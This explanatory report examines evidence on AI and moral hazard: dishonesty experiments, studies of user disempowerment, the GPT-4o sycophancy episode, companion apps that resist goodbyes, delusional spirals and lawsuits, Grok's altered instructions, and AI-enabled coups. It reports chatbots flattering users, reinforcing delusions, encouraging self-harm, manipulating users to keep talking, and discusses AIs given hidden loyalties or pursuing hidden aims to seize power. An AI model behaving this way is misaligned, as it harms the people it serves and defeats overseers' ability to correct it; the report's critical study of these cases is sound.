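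Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. Without advice, the average was 3.98, so some people were already lying. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59, more than doubling the exaggeration from 0.48 to 1.09. Human advice to lie had almost the same effect (4.58). Advice to be honest, whether from an AI or a human, made no significant difference. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports the same pattern from a very similar design, with an average of 4.99 after dishonest AI advice and 4.22 after honest advice or none.

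Participants guessed no better than chance whether a person or an AI had written the advice. Telling them the source didn't help, since those who knew their dishonest advice came from an AI still reported an average of 4.61. In earlier studies cited by Leib and colleagues, people said they were reluctant to let AI make ethical decisions. People's stated trust in AI may therefore not predict well how they react to its advice.

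Advice to be honest may have failed because everyone already knew that lying was wrong, whereas advice to lie gave participants an excuse they hadn't had. Participants who knew the source of their advice rated how justifiable lying was on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 41 after dishonest advice and 28 after honest advice. They also thought lying was more common after dishonest advice. This fits the experiments on quarrels, in which people readily accepted an AI's assurance that they had behaved well. But people don't accept every moral opinion from an AI. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice. Together, the two experiments suggest that an AI can give people permission more easily than it can restrain them, though neither tested long conversations with an adviser they trusted.

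The experiment doesn't show how often an AI would recommend lying, because the researchers trained GPT-J to recommend it and then kept only coherent, clear texts. A commercial chatbot might refuse, or might hint at the lie in a way users find easier to accept.

### Sharing the blame

Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility for their report between themselves and their adviser, on a scale from 0 (entirely the participant's) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). The average was 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one, so participants kept most of the responsibility and assigned about as much to an AI adviser as to a human.

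This sharing of blame doesn't seem to explain the lying. When the researchers controlled for other factors, participants who thought lying was justifiable or common reported higher numbers, but those who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not. These are correlations, and people may have decided lying was justifiable after they had lied.

People may assign blame differently when the AI performs the act itself. A seller whose AI wrote a false sentence can say that she didn't write it, whereas someone who misreports his own die roll on an AI's advice can only say that he took bad advice. The participants were also judging their own responsibility, and a cheated buyer or a court might divide it differently.

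In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Köbis holds users responsible if they encourage unethical behaviour, even subtly, and developers if they leave out basic safeguards. He also blames designs that invite vague instructions, and proposes limits on instructions that state only a goal in fields such as finance and healthcare. Stored instructions may not show who is to blame because, as Rahwan points out, a request to maximise profit can be innocent. A system that asks "May I overstate your income?" before doing so would leave clearer evidence of the user's intention and prevent her from claiming she didn't know.

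### Small stakes and anonymous players

A sceptic could say that these experiments are weak evidence about serious dishonesty. Full cheating on the die rolls earned participants only 25 extra cents, paid by the researchers. They may have regarded the task as a game and a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to play for profit. People might cheat more for larger rewards, or less if they risked their career or reputation.

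Köbis and colleagues reply that the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax game resembles real tax compliance. Cheating in the tax task also had a victim, the Red Cross, and some participants still tried to hide income from it even though participants supported it strongly (5.7 on a seven-point scale).

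This reply defends the tasks convincingly, but it only partly supports the claim about delegation. The validation studies compared people's behaviour in a task with their own behaviour elsewhere, so they don't show that someone who turns a dial towards profit in a laboratory would let an AI lie to her customers. The fall in honesty might also be smaller where people can lie unobserved. Because the rolls appeared on a screen, participants knew that the researchers could see the true numbers, and this version of the task tends to make people more honest, which makes the control group's 95% a high starting point.

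Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. People may find it easier to be generous when they have to settle on a plan in advance. Whether delegation improves or worsens behavior probably depends on what the AI makes easier. For example, a dial that sets how much the AI prioritizes profit makes it easy to be selfish.

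In both the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. This preference might limit cheating if people can refuse to delegate, but it might disappear when the task is a long tax return instead of ten die rolls.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

US authorities have sued the company behind a rent-setting program over alleged price-fixing, and acted against a tool that produced false customer reviews from vague instructions. These cases show that software can serve dishonest ends when users specify little more than the result they want, but not whether the same landlords and businesses would have cheated without it.

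An online marketplace could test this by randomly giving some sellers an AI that writes their listings and leaving others to write their own. Inspectors would compare the listings with the goods. If false claims were more common with the AI, the marketplace would still need to check whether sellers wanted them, because an AI can invent a feature by mistake. It could require some of the sellers using the AI to confirm each factual claim before publication. If Köbis and colleagues are right, this should remove much of the increase, because a seller who has to confirm that a damp cellar is dry can no longer avoid stating the lie. If the false claims persisted, vague instructions to the AI would be a poor explanation for them.

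Such a test would need nearly 4,000 listings in each group to detect a rise in false listings from 10% to 12% at the usual statistical standards.

Tax authorities could learn more about behaviour at higher stakes by introducing an AI assistant at different times in different regions and auditing a random sample of returns in each. Simply comparing people who use AI tax software with people who don't would be misleading, because those who choose AI may already be less honest. If deliberate under-reporting rose each time the assistant was introduced, especially with versions that accept a general goal such as a lower tax bill, the effect would appear to hold outside the laboratory. If under-reporting stayed the same or fell in several such trials, perhaps because people feared the stored record of their instructions, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to how people behave when they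 have more to lose.

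## What records of real conversations show

The die-roll experiments involved strangers and stakes of a few cents. In ordinary use, people tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and savings, and the companies that run the chatbots hold the transcripts. Studies of these transcripts can estimate how often problems occur.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233.

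The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The woman with the job offer could be disempowered in all three ways. The chatbot might assure her that her friend is jealous, which it can't know. She might ask whether leaving would be selfish and adopt its verdict without working out what she thinks she owes her friend. Or she might send her friend a message that the chatbot wrote, and later feel that the words weren't hers.

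Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the researchers mostly rated whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rating for beliefs depends on the AI's behaviour. In severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. The ratings for values and actions depend more on the user, who in severe cases systematically hands over her moral judgement or lets the AI make many decisions across her life. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. The approximate rates per conversation come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

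| What is distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These averages include many low-risk conversations. About 40% of all the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% did.

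When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it did so more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already suspected than by inventing facts, which was rare. These suspicions were typically about what another person thought or felt. In some severe cases, Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user. Users generally asked for such judgments and rarely disputed them, so Anthropic concludes that they are not being passively manipulated. That conclusion seems hasty, because a woman who asks whether her friend is jealous isn't asking to be told whatever will please her.

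The empty cell in the table is weak evidence against the value corruption that Dai feared. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not think anything is wrong. The screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the rates leave out people who used Claude to manipulate others.

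The ratings are rough. On a test set of 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level matters a lot for rare categories. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs is about five times as common as severe potential, so if the classifier wrongly rated one moderate case in ten as severe, about half of the reported severe cases would really be moderate. In a separate test, the first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

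### From rates to people

Even a rate of 1 in 1,300 adds up at the scale of a popular chatbot. Sharma and colleagues imagine one that has 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude. The number with severe potential for distorted beliefs would be

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 a day.

This figure counts conversations, so estimating how many people are affected requires a further assumption. If each affected user had five such conversations a day, about 15,000 users would be affected. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who has three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have about a 57% chance of at least one severe case in a year. But severe cases are more common among users who are in distress, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it, so a smaller group of people probably has many of them.

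OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious trouble. These per-user rates are easier to convert into numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in the month of publication, according to a report cited by Sharma and colleagues.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
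|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. None of the rows measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, because someone who is already ill may turn to a chatbot just as they might to a search engine or a friend.

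False alarms could also account for much of the total. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A rate of 0.07% means 700 people in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.06% of healthy users would flag about 600 in a million even if nobody were ill. The post doesn't give the detector's error rate, and outsiders can't measure it without the transcripts.

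### What users liked, and the trend over time

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used to identify these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They presumably didn't know the beliefs were false, so a company that relies on complaints would miss these cases.

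These ratings don't necessarily make training worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an AI to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often answers were disempowering. The model had been trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, and its scores evidently didn't favour disempowering answers as much as users' ratings did, though they didn't counteract that preference either.

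The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which a single release wouldn't explain. The share also rose within riskier topics, so a shift toward those topics doesn't explain the rise alone.

A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations, 500 of them to complain about basic mistakes, and 30 of the 1,000 conversations (3%) are potentially disempowering. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 30 conversations make up 5% of the remaining 600. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and they also suggest that users may have grown more willing to confide in an AI. They couldn't tell which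 explanation was right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight in training. The change came in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within days, users were complaining about the flattery. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive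 actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to the combined effect of several changes in the update, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

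A simple model shows how separately harmless changes can add up to this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on how agreeable it is, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If agreeableness has a weight of *w* and the main reward has the rest, the scores are

honest: 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 6 + 3*w*.

Training favours flattery over honesty once *w* is more than a third. If *w* starts at zero and three changes would each add 0.15, one or two of them raise it to at most 0.30, so training still favours honesty. All three raise it to 0.45, so training favours flattery.

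OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. It had also given the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but such a test can't reveal a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and user data instead, a decision it later called wrong.

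On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let faults in behaviour block a release even when ratings look good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and announce even small updates.

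This episode is better evidence about training than most records of real use. The model changed within days while its users stayed much the same, so the sudden flattery is very unlikely to have come from a change in what people asked. But only OpenAI's own early assessment identifies which change caused it, and the company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also did not report how many people had acted on the advice.

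### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many have a commercial reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when someone tries to leave. GPT played the user and, after four replies from the companion, sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 answers to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by hand into six tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

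Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said what she wants, so researchers can see that a reply works against it without a theory of her deeper values. An app's operator could check for the same behaviour just as easily. Researchers can't tell from the transcripts whether someone designed the behaviour or the companions picked it up from their training data. The audit used simulated users and tested the apps after only a few friendly messages, so real users with a year of shared history might get different replies.

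### Transcripts of delusional spirals

Over weeks of conversation, some users have come to believe that they have made a great discovery or awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot. Journalists call such cases "AI psychosis" or delusional spirals. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained chat logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled each message using 28 definitions, and on a test sample it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

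The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages, for instance by telling someone that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". They described themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or the most absorbed users may be the ones who turn to romance.

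The chatbot's safeguards worked unevenly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives the share of these cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence as 17% in one place and as a third in others.

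Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group and left out logs that showed no delusions, so their sample can't show how common delusional spirals are. Without a comparison group, it also can't show whether these users received more flattery than people who stayed well.

Adele Lopez's forum report *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) is less systematic still, and is best read as a collection of cases. She searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and came to think psychosis was the wrong label for much of what she saw. She describes AI characters that seem to persist from one conversation to the next because users save text that recreates them, sometimes in another company's chatbot. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues similarly pasted a ritual message into many conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality.

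Lopez compares these characters to parasites, which can harm their hosts without intending to. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, considers what this comparison would predict. That is the right question, because something can spread without being an agent, as chain letters do when people copy them. Lopez traced most of her cases to GPT-4o, and Moore and colleagues attribute 81% of the chats they studied to it, though they couldn't identify the model for nine participants. GPT-4o was also the main model in the most popular chatbot, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

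### Whether newer models do better

*DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on 677 cases built from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced spirals. Every model gets the same user messages, so any consistent difference in the responses must come from the models and not from how popular they are. Current chatbots still showed behaviour typical of spirals. The test may make some of them look worse than they are, because another model wrote the earlier replies in each transcript, and a better model might have kept the conversation from getting that far.

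In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London concluded that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised users to seek help. The Insider reported this in a Russian-language article, *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*.

OpenAI also reports progress, estimating in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, of 39% to 52%. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure such progress. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge only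 over time. So far the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they might miss a slowly growing delusion that involves neither.

### Cases before the courts

Lawsuits can provide a long transcript along with what happened to the user, which the large studies lack. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in October. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Death Lawsuit* reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and GPT-4o. The parents allege that the chatbot drew up schedules for stopping her seizure medicine within weeks, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and told her that her symptoms were her brain readjusting. She shared her worries about stopping the medicine with the chatbot at least 158 times, according to The Insider, so it had many chances to send her back to a doctor.

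OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models were better at recognising urgent situations, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after Wan's death and more than nine months after the sycophancy episode.

Wan already wanted to take less of the medicine. She was about to lose her job, needed another to stay in the United States, and felt that the drug was slowing her speech in interviews. She might still have reduced the dose without the chatbot, but it is much harder to say whether she would have stopped so fast and without telling her neurologist. A similar question arises in a lawsuit by a Californian with bipolar disorder, who claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had (Law360, *Calif. Man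 Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). An AI can do serious harm by reinforcing a belief it did not originate.

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI. The company responded in court that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI reports that a court has since combined a number of mental health cases into a single proceeding in California.

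The number of suits is a poor measure of the number of injuries. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states coordinated their actions and share lawyers, and that their complaints repeat long passages word for word. The states' complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight. Lawyers also choose cases with terrible outcomes, and people whom a chatbot talked out of a dangerous plan have no reason to sue.

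### Finding a control group

None of these records show what would have happened without the AI. A man who tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, picked up the idea from a website, or come to believe it through the chatbot's suggestions. Earlier messages can sometimes rule out the last possibility, but they can't show whether he would have recovered sooner if the chatbot had disagreed with him. Researchers have answered this kind of question for ordinary quarrels with the randomised experiments on flattery, but they couldn't ethically run one that encouraged delusions.

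Companies could learn more from tests they already run. OpenAI gave its April 2025 update to some users and not to others, which was the beginnings of a controlled experiment, but it looked at ratings and usage. It could also have compared how often users in each group later showed signs of delusion or severe distress. Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% of users would take roughly 150,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but they would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Outsiders would have to trust the company's count unless it shared the data. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases.

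## Misuse by those who control or use AI systems, and the rules against it

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by accident, but other people have deliberately used AI systems to influence people without telling them. The deliberate cases show that misuse happens, but the idea of moral hazard also includes the claim that access to an AI tempts people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. A case supports that claim only if there is some reason to think the people involved would have behaved better without the AI.

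### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, the social network he also owns. An operator can change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model, by editing the instructions it receives before each conversation.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process to make an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks and monitor its answers around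 the clock.

In July, after Musk complained that Grok repeated the views of established news media, xAI itself changed the instructions. It told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that for 16 hours had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The New York Times later put the same political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. It reported that by 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while some others had moved to the left.

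*TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they intended it. In Grok's case, only some of this is established. xAI admitted that Grok's instructions were changed and that its answers changed with them. But xAI did not publicly name the person behind the May change, and the claim that Musk ordered it remains speculation.

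By xAI's own account, the February and May cases fit the moral hazard of control quite well. One employee could change what a very large audience read, and did so without permission. The review process was meant to require a second person's approval, but in practice the employee could make the change without it. The July case is weaker evidence of temptation, because Musk had stated his aims openly and would presumably have promoted the same views without Grok. Many of his supporters would also say that he was correcting a bias.

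In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting". The answers alone don't show whether the flattery came from users' prompts, from training or from an instruction.

All these episodes became public because the results were absurd or offensive. If an employee had made Grok's answers slightly more favorable to one candidate, users might never have noticed. The known cases therefore can't show how often operators give in to this temptation.

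### Paid to steer

Advertising gives an operator a steady reason to influence users, even if nobody at the company has a political aim. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what ChatGPT says. Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would carry no advertising, because advertising would create an incentive to serve interests other than the user's. Advertising does create that incentive, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so also had a commercial reason to say this.

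Suppose ten million people a month ask a chatbot which mattress to buy, and it recommends one brand to 30% of them. The brand's maker offers the chatbot's operator £50 for each sale. If the operator raises the share to 32%, another 200,000 people receive the recommendation each month. If one in ten of them buys, the operator earns an extra £1 million a month. No single user could detect the change, since the mattress may be good.

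An outside tester could detect it by asking the question about 8,400 times before the deal and 8,400 times after. But the tester would have to know when the deal began, and an ordinary update to the model might move the figure by as much. OpenAI's promise also leaves a less direct incentive in place, because a company that sells advertising space earns more when people talk for longer, even if no advertiser influences the answers. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check this.

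### An experiment on Reddit

An AI's users have less power than its operator, but there are far more of them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first inferred the age, sex, location and politics of the person being answered from their earlier posts.

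Neither the forum's members nor its moderators knew about the experiment. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team agreed not to publish its results.

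These facts are well established, but the experiment's main finding is not. According to a draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. No journal reviewed the draft, and the team hadn't randomly assigned members to human or AI comments. The rate for human comments also includes remarks by people who were hardly trying.

Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that access to an AI system tempts people to misuse it. The researchers were not propagandists, and they were risking their careers. They defended the work as socially important and said that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The same team probably would not have written 1,700 comments by hand in the voices of invented victims. In one prompt, they also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. This recalls the laboratory participants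 who cheated more readily when a machine did the lying. But psychologists deceived people in experiments long before chatbots existed, so this team might have found another way to deceive users.

### A propaganda site that changed its tools

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a campaign with links to the Russian state. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. The researchers could tell partly because the operators had left traces of their prompts in some articles, including a request for a cynical tone towards the US government. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones.

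The study shows that the site used AI and published more, but not that anyone voted differently as a result. It also gives little evidence that AI tempts people into misuse, because the site was publishing propaganda before it had the model. AI makes harm easier for people who already intend it. Temptation matters more for people like the Zurich researchers, who would probably have found the old methods too laborious or too uncomfortable.

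### Taking power with fewer people

The largest temptation would be to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, might do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think that the people most likely to try are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

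Even dictators now need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out decisions, and any of these people may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI systems did this work, a ruler would need fewer people's consent. They identify three ways this could make a coup easier.

Leaders of institutions could make an AI workforce obey only them. A president, for example, could replace the officials in the tax office, the police and the army with AI systems that follow only his instructions. An official who receives an illegal order can resign, leak it or delay, but these systems would do none of these.

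Someone with access to an AI's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it serves that person while appearing to serve everyone. An army could then adopt the system without knowing about it. The person behind Grok's May change altered only its instructions, and the effect was obvious within hours. A loyalty acquired in training would not appear in the instructions, so publishing them would not reveal it.

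A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities. Davidson and colleagues describe how senior officials in an AI project or a government could use superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking to increase their power until they could stage a coup. Nobody else would have comparable tools to notice or resist them.

They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. Governments should oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. A president who wanted to subvert both the army and the police would then have to corrupt several companies' products instead of one.

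One objection is that the argument assumes abilities AI may not acquire soon, and that seizing a state also takes weapons, buildings and public obedience. The scenario depends on institutions having handed much of their work to AI, which would take time and give people a chance to stop the handover. Another objection is that rival companies have AI of similar quality, so nobody has exclusive access. This gives some protection today, but it would weaken if one company's AI sped up that company's research so much that the others fell far behind.

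Another possible objection is that human coups are a distraction from the danger that AI will seize power for itself, or even that a successful coup would at least prove that the AI obeyed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* accepted the point about obedience but thought the two dangers were linked, because a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with enormous power and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. An AI with a hidden aim of its own could then achieve it where it would otherwise have failed.

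The remedies can also conflict with other safety measures. An AI that refuses illegitimate orders has to decide which orders are illegitimate, and if it is wrong, the people in charge may be unable to correct it. A corrigible AI avoids that danger but is more useful to a director who wants to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues describe how an AI-enabled coup could happen, but nobody has attempted one, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely it is.

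### Who gets the dangerous version

In 2026, AI companies began to reserve their most dangerous capabilities for selected users. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2 and to users it has approved as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the only difference is that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

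Limiting access to approved users makes sense for a capability that one bad user could turn into a disaster. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use an AI to attack a hospital's computers. A million users would include about ten such people. Among 1,000 approved users, the expected number is 0.01, even if the approval process is no better than chance at spotting them. Meanwhile, the hospital's security staff can use the unrestricted version to find and repair weaknesses.

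But the same restriction creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. If one political party had an AI that planned and persuaded far better than anyone else's, the danger would be that its rivals didn't have it. Giving such a system to several groups that distrust each other would reduce that danger but add more potential misusers. The right number of users therefore depends on what the system can do. Very few people should have a tool for designing viruses, each under close supervision, whereas a tool for political strategy is more dangerous if only one party has it than if everyone does.

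A company that decides who can use its AI system also gains power. It can favour friends and customers, and it always gives itself access. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. Rules can also add to a company's power. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Strict testing might be wise and also benefit the companies that can afford it.

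### What the rules forbid

The strictest law on manipulation by AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. A technique can break the law through its effect alone, so nobody has to prove intent or decide whether software has intentions.

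However, the rule applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The meditation app that kept a grieving customer paying £12 a month would probably fall outside the rule, unless a regulator could show that its customers suffered more serious harm. A chatbot that moves millions of voters by a fraction of a point each might also fall outside it, since no individual decision looks badly distorted.

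The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires every company that makes a model this capable to manage such risks.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind set its own threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that would lead to severe harm. Google would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing such a model. Words such as "substantially" leave the company a great deal of discretion, and there is no agreed test for them.

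In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks before releasing a model, because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It chose instead to address persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. This approach is defensible if the main danger is an individual propagandist whose account OpenAI can close, but less convincing if the danger is a gradual shift in what a whole population believes, or if OpenAI itself is doing the persuading.

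Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and is used in training it. Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling a user how it is influencing her. Operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users' basic interests. These limits mainly concern Claude's own influence, so they don't determine when it should help a user write one-sided copy.

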